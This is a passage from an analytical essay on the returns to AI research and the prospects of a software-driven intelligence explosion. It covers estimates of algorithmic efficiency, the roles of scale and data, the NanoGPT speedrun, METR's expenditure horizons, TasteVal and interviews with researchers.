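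The two kinds of efficiency need not improve together, since experiments consist largely of training while AI researchers run on inference. If σ is below 1, the kind that improves more slowly limits progress, so the returns to research have to be above 1 for both. Epoch AI warned that better software might hardly reduce the compute experiments need, in which case efficiency gains would not overcome the shortage of experimental compute.

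The estimate of 0.89 in Whitfill and Wu's robustness check depends on the same assumption. If we accept that assumption, labour and compute look more like complements, but complementarity becomes much less of an obstacle to an explosion.

More efficient algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments if those experiments have to be near frontier size. Companies normally use better algorithms to train a more capable model with at least as much compute as before, so an experiment at, say, 1 percent of that size still needs at least as much compute too. A company could instead keep the capability of its largest model fixed and let both the training run and the experiments shrink. For a while it could run more and more copies of the same AI researcher on its chips, but it would not get a smarter one until it used some of the freed compute for a larger training run.

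## Where the efficiency gains came from: new ideas, larger scale or better data

Most estimates of r for AI divide the rate of software progress, usually put at about threefold a year, by the growth of research inputs. They also assume that research produced all of this progress. Both the rate and the assumption are doubtful. Recent experiments suggest that much of the measured gain came from running a few old ideas at a larger scale and from better training data.

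### Inferring the rate from released models

Outsiders can't observe a company's algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the models it releases. The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

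The measured rate of progress also depends on the chosen level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, which means roughly threefold progress a year. The compute needed for 88 percent accuracy halved every 0.67 months, which means almost 250,000-fold progress a year.

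The other method is to fit one equation to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss, which is the size of a model's errors in predicting the next word of a text. Leaving out the size of the model, their equation is roughly

ln(loss) = constant − b × ln(training data) − c × year

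Here b is the benefit of more data, and c is the benefit of a year's progress with the amount of data unchanged. The ratio c/b is the growth rate of efficiency. For example, if ten times the data lowers the loss by 10 percent and a year's progress lowers it by 5 percent, that progress has the same effect as using about three times as much data. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months.

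Later studies used broader tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks into one capability score, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The table gives the yearly gains in training efficiency from these studies, as Ho lists them, and his own best guess.

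| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data for the range | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted equation | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, comparing individual models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Anson Ho's guess for all of training, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

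Ho's guess is at the upper end partly because the other figures mostly miss progress in post-training. Forecasters often use lower numbers. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines inference and training estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

### Are all companies equally good?

The equation used by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this can distort the result. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms can beat its rivals using a modest amount of data, so it doesn't collect more, while the rivals make up for weaker algorithms with huge datasets. Models trained on more data will then seem hardly better than models trained on less. The fitted b will be too low, and c/b, the estimated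 rate of progress, will be too high. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, the error goes the other way.

Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The method's estimate was 93 percent when better algorithms were paired with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 percent when they were paired with larger ones (a correlation of 0.5).

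Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed give a value for b of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means that the fit overstates progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain by nine would leave a gain of only 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of b could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

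Anson Ho, whose paper the objection targets, calls it potentially devastating. He still thinks efficiency grows several-fold a year, because different methods and some direct comparisons support this. In one such comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 from 2020 on a broad multiple-choice exam after about the same amount of training compute, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year. But most of these methods rely on models that companies chose to build and release, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Training old and new designs under the same conditions avoids this problem.

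### Rebuilding the old models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and calculated how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

Most improvements were small. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, a newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) 1.17 times, and better schedules for the speed of learning less than 1.05 times. The biggest gains came from changing how the network rescales its internal signals, which made training 1.87 times as efficient, and from a better optimiser, which made it 1.67 times as efficient.

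The gains also overlapped. Undoing four of the changes together made the model 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part has improved.

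The combined gain at this small scale was 7.9-fold, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time. Published estimates for improvements that the experiments did not cover, including better data, raise the total to about 76-fold. The method of Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same period, 2012 to 2023.

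To find out where the rest came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is the training compute in arithmetic operations, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises, so a transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute C using less compute, by a factor that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in C almost doubles this factor.

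In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at about 10^15 operations to 29-fold at about 3 × 10^16. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) The benefit of the newer improvements to the transformer did not grow with scale in this way. Undoing four of them changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so they help large and small models about equally.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Under guidelines that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as big on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. The old rule did little harm in small training runs but wasted a lot of compute in large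 ones.

The total efficiency gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The first two, which depend on compute, account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

This extrapolation goes several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the total is very uncertain. It would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860 if the gap were 25 percent larger. The earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10^23 operations and got a total of more than 20,000. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to train large LSTMs than large transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two changes contribute most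 of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

They may even have underestimated the role of scale, because they counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which this gain grows with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

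### How rising compute can look like research

If researchers discovered nothing after the modern transformer and companies only trained larger ones, measured efficiency could still rise. According to Gundlach and colleagues, compute growth at the historical rate of about fourfold a year would raise efficiency by 63 percent a year measured against the LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary transformer. If companies also doubled their research effort every year, the steady-growth shortcut would give r = 0.7 from the LSTM figure, even though the extra research achieved nothing.

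Researchers made real discoveries, but much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs. Forethought used the earlier version of the paper to calculate how much would have happened without them. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Holding training runs at that size lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13, which roughly halves r. Even this slower progress comes almost entirely from the one-off switch to the transformer.

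Needing more compute to get the full benefit of an idea is different from lacking the compute to test it. The transformer was already several times better than the LSTM in tiny experiments, so its discoverers could see that it worked without an enormous computer, but they needed one to get the full benefit. A company with unlimited researchers and fixed hardware could therefore test its ideas and still miss most of the gains that past ideas brought. Whitfill and colleagues go further and use a model that assumes algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. That assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so the model isn't independent evidence that one can't happen.

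Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they looked for ideas that would work well at large scale. They had little reason to look for ideas that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. If hardware stopped growing, Cunningham and colleagues argue, researchers would look for such ideas, as many academics with small budgets already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

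The reply is plausible, but we don't know how many good small-scale ideas there are to find. The ablations are slightly discouraging, because many of the improvements came from papers whose experiments were about as small as those of Gundlach and colleagues, yet the improvements together achieved little at that scale. But their inventors were usually not trying to make the best possible small model, and human researchers may have missed ideas that a much larger AI workforce would find.

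### How much compute did the discoveries take?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a related study in which a University of Chicago team sorted innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help little, or even do harm, until models are large. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a transformer needs, is of the second kind. It dates from 2019, when models were small and memory was rarely a problem, and it became important as models grew.

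The team then tested several innovations on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, three that should help at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient, while multi-query attention made no difference. Based on earlier work, the team estimates that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson suggests that innovations that depend on compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. This is a rough judgement because the team trained models of only one size and relied on published work for the rest.

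Josephson concludes that a shortage of compute would make the most valuable ideas hard to find. Davidson points out that progress hasn't slowed despite fewer full-scale experiments. Josephson replies that an experiment now called "small", such as one on a few hundred H100 chips, is small only for a leading company. It still uses a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago, or compared with what independent researchers can get.

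*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute behind the experiments in the original papers for 36 pre-training innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, mainly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and so need no full training run to check the result.

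About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), slower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The experiments behind successful ideas have therefore become smaller relative to the biggest models, which is evidence against the view that only experiments near the scale of those models matter.

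However, Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. These tests are essential for some ideas. The mistake in the 2020 guidelines was hard to see in small runs, and finding it required many larger ones. Barnett also had no access to the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures show that many useful ideas take little compute to try once someone has thought of them, but they don't measure how much compute it takes to find out which of a hundred ideas is worth using.

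### The case for data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that recent gains came mainly from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Forecasters usually count gains from better data as algorithmic, because they divide AI progress into only compute and algorithms.

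Millidge also points to spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. He offers no detailed measurements and says he is arguing from experience. As a simple test, he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took seven published training recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while updating the recipe over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gain came from data.

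Together, the newest recipe and the newest data improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. That is less than the factor of 44 that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. Patel and Han conclude from the benchmark scores that improvements in data and recipes are mostly independent, but the gains evidently overlap when measured in compute.

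Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from a single case. The program nanochat can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into roughly 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code better suited to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. These figures are guesses, and other divisions would fit the total equally well.

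Data may matter less at the frontier. Small models can learn from only a limited amount of text, so they benefit from careful selection. Large models can also learn from mediocre text, and keeping only the best leaves them with too little. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han raise the same concern, and add that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

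Ho and colleagues based the original threefold estimate on how well models predict a fixed set of ordinary texts. Training on exam-style questions probably does little to improve those predictions, so it explains rising benchmark scores better than it explains that estimate. Anson Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on artificial data and still found rapid progress. But he also thinks better data explains the past year's progress more easily than larger scale does, because models improved a lot while training compute grew little.

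Some of the gains from better data depend on scale. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can't by itself produce a model better than any before it.

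### What data progress means for labour

If better data drives progress, extra workers may be more useful than the other estimates suggest. Thousands of specialists can write questions, record how they solve problems or build practice environments for AI systems without duplicating much of each other's work. AI systems might also do a lot of this work. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, says that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, although every trial would use some compute.

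Much of the labour behind the data doesn't appear in the estimates of r. Counts of company staff and counts of papers both leave out the contractors of Scale AI and Surge AI. The effect on r is probably modest. If outside data work makes up a fifth of research spending and grows fourfold a year, while the other inputs and efficiency triple, including it lowers r from 1 to 0.95. The omission matters more for a company that doubles only its own researchers, because the outside fifth of the effort then stays the same.

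A bigger concern is that the best sources may run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same web archive, and nobody can keep improving the selection forever. Cunningham and colleagues also regard filtering as a one-time gain, but think companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that companies can improve training data by collecting what skilled people already know until AI systems surpass the experts who write it. After that, AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks whose results they can check. Davidson expects this to slow every further step in AI progress, perhaps by 50 percent, but not to change whether each step is faster than the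 last.

In the Jones equation, this means a lower θ and the same r. But the estimates of r come from years when companies could draw on a large stock of human knowledge that their researchers had not produced. If this stock supplied part of the efficiency growth, dividing all of that growth by the growth in research effort gave too high an estimate of r.

### Which way r moves

The table shows how much some of these findings could matter. It assumes that research effort triples every year, so threefold software progress a year gives r = 1.

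| Assumption about software progress | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's guess for all of training | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Half the usual rate, with training compute held fixed | 1.7-fold | 0.5 |
| Patel and Han's rate for small models | 1.57-fold | 0.41 |
| Whitfill's first-pass correction for unequal software | 1.13-fold | 0.11 |

The reductions should not all be multiplied together. Patel and Han's rate is low partly because small models miss the gains from scale, so halving it would count the same effect twice. Starting from Davidson and Houlden's figures carries the same risk, because their factor of 9/16 already allows for the end of hardware growth. The other adjustments can be combined. If Ho is right about the tenfold rate and half of it depends on growing training runs, r is about 1.05, almost exactly at the threshold.

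Forethought argues that the importance of scale could also raise expectations for future progress. If larger computers make new kinds of ideas worthwhile, an AI workforce that starts with much more hardware than today's companies have may find improvements that past estimates don't cover. The historical r is therefore a less reliable guide, since it could be too high or too low, but the argument doesn't provide a replacement estimate.

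## Controlled tasks: the NanoGPT speedrun and TasteVal

Results from small research problems are easier to interpret than company data, in which labour and compute grow together. Everyone works towards the same measurable goal on the same hardware, organisers can record the resources each improvement required, and experimenters can add labour while keeping experimental compute fixed. Two such problems have produced useful numbers for AI. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, and TasteVal is a set of research tasks on which AI models compete with human experts.

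### A contest to train a model in minutes

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. Contestants can change the training recipe but not the hardware or the target loss, and anyone can build on the code from the record run.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted these records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times as fast, and inventions made it 1.6 times as fast. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention,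 compared with a third of the later ones. In June 2026, AI-driven work by the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected by Backlist (2026).

Recent progress has mostly come in small steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes, ten to the model and its training and six to the engineering, which each saved between half a second and four seconds. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the computation behind each record and finds that it fell almost in step with the time, although a contestant could in principle win by using the chips better without reducing computation. The speedrun is therefore a reasonable measure of training efficiency, at least for one very small model.

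### What an hour of work buys

In *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records took. Two contributors remembered spending about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. For the full set of records, METR asked a language model to estimate the hours from the code and related discussions. Its estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. For records since January 2025, this gives about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of speed-up, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. At this rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours.

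The two contributors each used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of chip time for all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the contributor with 18 records, compute made up about 4 percent of the total cost, assuming those records took as long on average as the six that METR asked about. By the cost-share rule, labour has a weight of about 0.96 in the speedrun, compared with a third in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI. The labour-only returns are therefore nearly the same as the full returns to research in the speedrun, which is not true of frontier AI.

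The size of those returns is less clear. The cost of a 1 percent speed-up stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones equation, this means β is close to zero, so r would be very large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

Using the whole history of the contest gives a very different result. By METR's estimates, the first $50,000 of work cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 3, and the next $200,000 cut it by only another 57 percent. Fitting the Jones equation to these two stages, with λ = 1, gives a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5. This estimate of r is too low, because the early contestants mostly copied published techniques and METR didn't count the labour of the people who invented them.

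It is also uncertain whether the labour needed for each record really held steady in the later stage. A language model estimated the hours from the successful code alone, which doesn't show how many ideas failed first. For one record it estimated 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40. If people now have to discard more ideas for each success, the true labour per record has risen. METR's figure also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about the contest. Spread over his 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24.

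### Spending the money on AI instead

METR then gave the same problem to six AI models. It started them from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100 chips for testing ideas. An AI system's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4 percent faster.

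These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a person needs $1,000 for a 1 percent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If a person needs $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked a few of the ideas, including a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found.

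The models were inefficient mainly in their use of compute. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so the AI labour cost perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 in a $10,000 run. For Opus 4.8, the labour cost about $700 to $2,000 for each 1 percent of improvement, less than METR's figure for people. METR attributes the inefficiency to its set-up, which gave the models constant access to many chips. It expects a better set-up would lower the cost without greatly increasing the largest speed-up the models could reach.

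Another trial used a lot of compute for a small gain. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked for two weeks on a separate track of the contest, where the aim is to reach the target in fewer training steps. They ran about 10,000 experiments, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and set a new record of 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

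In August 2026, METR (2026) compared seven long-running optimisation problems, including the speedrun and Stockfish. None showed a clear acceleration, although AI systems had contributed to records in two of them. This is weak evidence about AI companies, which can put far more AI labour into a problem than the hobbyists and small teams behind most public records.

### The apple-picking model

Many people have noticed that AI systems make quick gains on a research problem and then get stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. If x is the money spent on people and y the money spent on AI, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

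share left = h × e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p·x)

Here h is the share of improvements that the AI system can find at all, and p and q are the rates at which people and AI, respectively, find improvements per dollar. Suppose AI can find 30 percent of the improvements and searches ten times as fast as people for the same money. The table shows how many improvements each would find alone if people find roughly 10 percent with the first $1,000.

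| Spending | Found by AI alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $8,000 | 30% | 55% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400, but it is best to stop spending on AI after about $1,350, when another dollar would produce just as much progress if spent on people. People then continue from a better starting point but make the same percentage progress per dollar as before. A new AI model with a longer horizon brings another jump in progress, followed by another stall.

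This matters for estimates of r because the Jones equation describes the state of the software with a single number, A. In that equation, two versions of a program that run equally fast are equally easy to improve. In the apple-picking model, one of them may have many easy improvements left, while the other has only hard ones. Doubling the number of copies of an AI model would add much less progress than doubling the number of people, even if one copy at first does as much as one person. Progress could still sustain itself without people, but only if each generation of AI finds enough improvements to extend the reach of the next, which depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current reach.

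METR's results partly fit Cunningham and Shetty's model. The oldest AIs stalled almost immediately, while the newer ones kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, up to several thousand dollars. Those are steeply diminishing returns, but not the hard limit in Cunningham and Shetty's model. Their model also leaves out people who use AI as an assistant, the compute that experiments need, and the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy improvements for AI to find.

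### TasteVal: better experiments on the same chip

If AI systems waste most of their experiments, a shortage of compute will limit them severely. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether better judgement can get better results from a fixed amount of compute. It has eight open-ended tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A human or AI "Researcher" decides which experiment to run, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of compute on a single H100 chip and runs one experiment at a time.

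Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. The best attempt on each task became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and check how soon the stronger one reached it. If an expert needed the full 40 hours and a model matched the expert's score after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This method favours the experts slightly, because it compares their best attempt with the average of six attempts by the model. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123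 for a run with a human expert.

This is direct evidence that better judgement can save compute, since everyone had the same chip, coding agent and task. It also bears on the dispute over compute bottlenecks, because making a company's experiments 2.3 times as informative would be like giving it 2.3 times as much experimental compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, this would raise research effort by about 75 percent, as much as a fivefold increase in staff would. If labour and compute are complements, it would also raise the maximum research effort that compute allows 2.3-fold.

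However, models that save compute don't necessarily reach much better final solutions. By the end of the 40 hours, Opus 5.5's improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 14 percent larger than that of the best experts. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Better judgement apparently helps researchers reach a good solution sooner, after which further gains are hard for everyone.

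The models also didn't win by having original ideas. An AI reviewer checked 540 of their final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. Most of the human submissions combined existing methods too, and none contained an invention. The best experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

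TasteVal is less informative about what more researchers would achieve, because each attempt has one Researcher and one queue of experiments. Ten Researchers sharing the same 40 hours could debate each proposal and pick the best, but they might also have the same ideas, as economists expect when λ is below 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that using many AI researchers at once requires its own technology, such as methods for coordinating teams of agents. In the past, such methods usually developed quickly enough, but they may become the bottleneck if the AI workforce grows very fast.

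### From small models to large ones

Some discoveries from the speedrun have worked on much larger models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, came out of the contest in 2024 and cut the speedrun's training time by 21 percent. Developers later used it for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Many smaller tricks probably don't transfer. The maintainer thought most of the AI systems' changes would be less useful for other models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the ideas that matter most at the frontier may gain much of their value from scale.

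Feedback is also unusually fast in both settings. A speedrun takes less than two minutes, and scoring a TasteVal solution usually takes under ten. At an AI company, researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn whether a change to pre-training works, and they often have to invent their own measures of progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the last difficulty by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had still seen their scores. But the result suggests that an AI system can look about twice as good on a tidy task as on a messier one.

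TasteVal also provides the research problem, but choosing a worthwhile problem is a large part of research. In Anthropic's TASTE, a separate benchmark, models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with its answers only about 77 percent of the time, so good judgement of this kind is hard even to define.

An extra person adds more in the speedrun than at a company that spends most of its research budget on compute. Compute is a few percent of the speedrun's budget, so an extra person can contribute almost fully. Choosing better experiments is worth little in the speedrun, because wasted experiments are so cheap. It is worth far more to the company, provided that AI systems can judge large experiments as well as small ones, which nobody has shown publicly.

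### Assigning labour and compute at random

An experiment inside an AI company would settle much of this. The company could randomly assign comparable teams to four groups that get the usual resources, more labour, more experimental compute, or more of both. Comparing the first two groups would show how much extra labour helps with the usual compute, and comparing the last two would show how much it helps with more compute. If labour and compute are complements, the speedup from adding both will be greater than the product of the speedups from adding each alone.

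Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the results of similar teams typically differ by a factor of two. With Ho and Whitfill's weights and λ = 1, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 26 percent, and an experiment would need about 145 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If λ is 0.4, as for Stockfish, it would need about 900 in each group. Two groups of 145 would cost about $2.6 million at TasteVal's average cost for human experts, even for small tasks. With AI Researchers, at $282 a run, they would cost about $80,000.

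Doubling would also be too small a change to reveal the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights and λ = 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace at any elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.71, the benefits of doubling each separately multiply to 1.91, which is hard to distinguish from 2. With tenfold increases, the separate benefits multiply to only about 6, compared with 10 for both together. A company can increase a team's labour tenfold by using AI, though not easily by adding people.

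No AI company has published an experiment of this kind. METR would like to compare people working with and without AI on problems such as the speedrun, but thinks even that would be hard to organise.

The closest experiment so far is a part of TasteVal in which Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Opus 5.0 thought while keeping its experimental compute at 40 hours. The model's compute multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest thinking setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. They then required the model to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the highest ordinary setting and cost 53 percent more. The 95 percent interval for this gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it could be due to chance. With the extra time, the model read more widely,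 often predicted results in advance, and decided beforehand when to abandon an experiment.

Extra AI labour can make up for some missing compute, at least when a single Researcher does more thinking. The same set-up could measure what extra researchers add at fixed compute by having two, four or eight copies of a model share the 40 hours of compute. Repeating the test with 10 or 80 hours would show whether extra researchers add more when compute is less scarce.

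## Asking researchers what more labour would do

Research managers at AI companies regularly choose between hiring people and renting more chips. They presumably have some idea of what each would add, and asking them costs far less than a randomised experiment. Several groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters such questions, about changes ranging from half as many researchers to 900 times as much labour.

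### Thirty fast copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replace each person at their company. Each copy has that person's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company gets extra chips to run the copies. The interviewees estimated how long several years' worth of ordinary progress would then take.

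Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, with high uncertainty. Hardware doesn't grow faster in this scenario, so software has to speed up by more than progress as a whole. The last column below shows by how much, assuming progress means growth in effective compute and a normal year brings fourfold growth from hardware and threefold growth from software.

| Researcher | Normal time | Time with 900 times the labour | Overall speed-up | Software speed-up |
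|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 | 3.3–4.4 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 | 21 |
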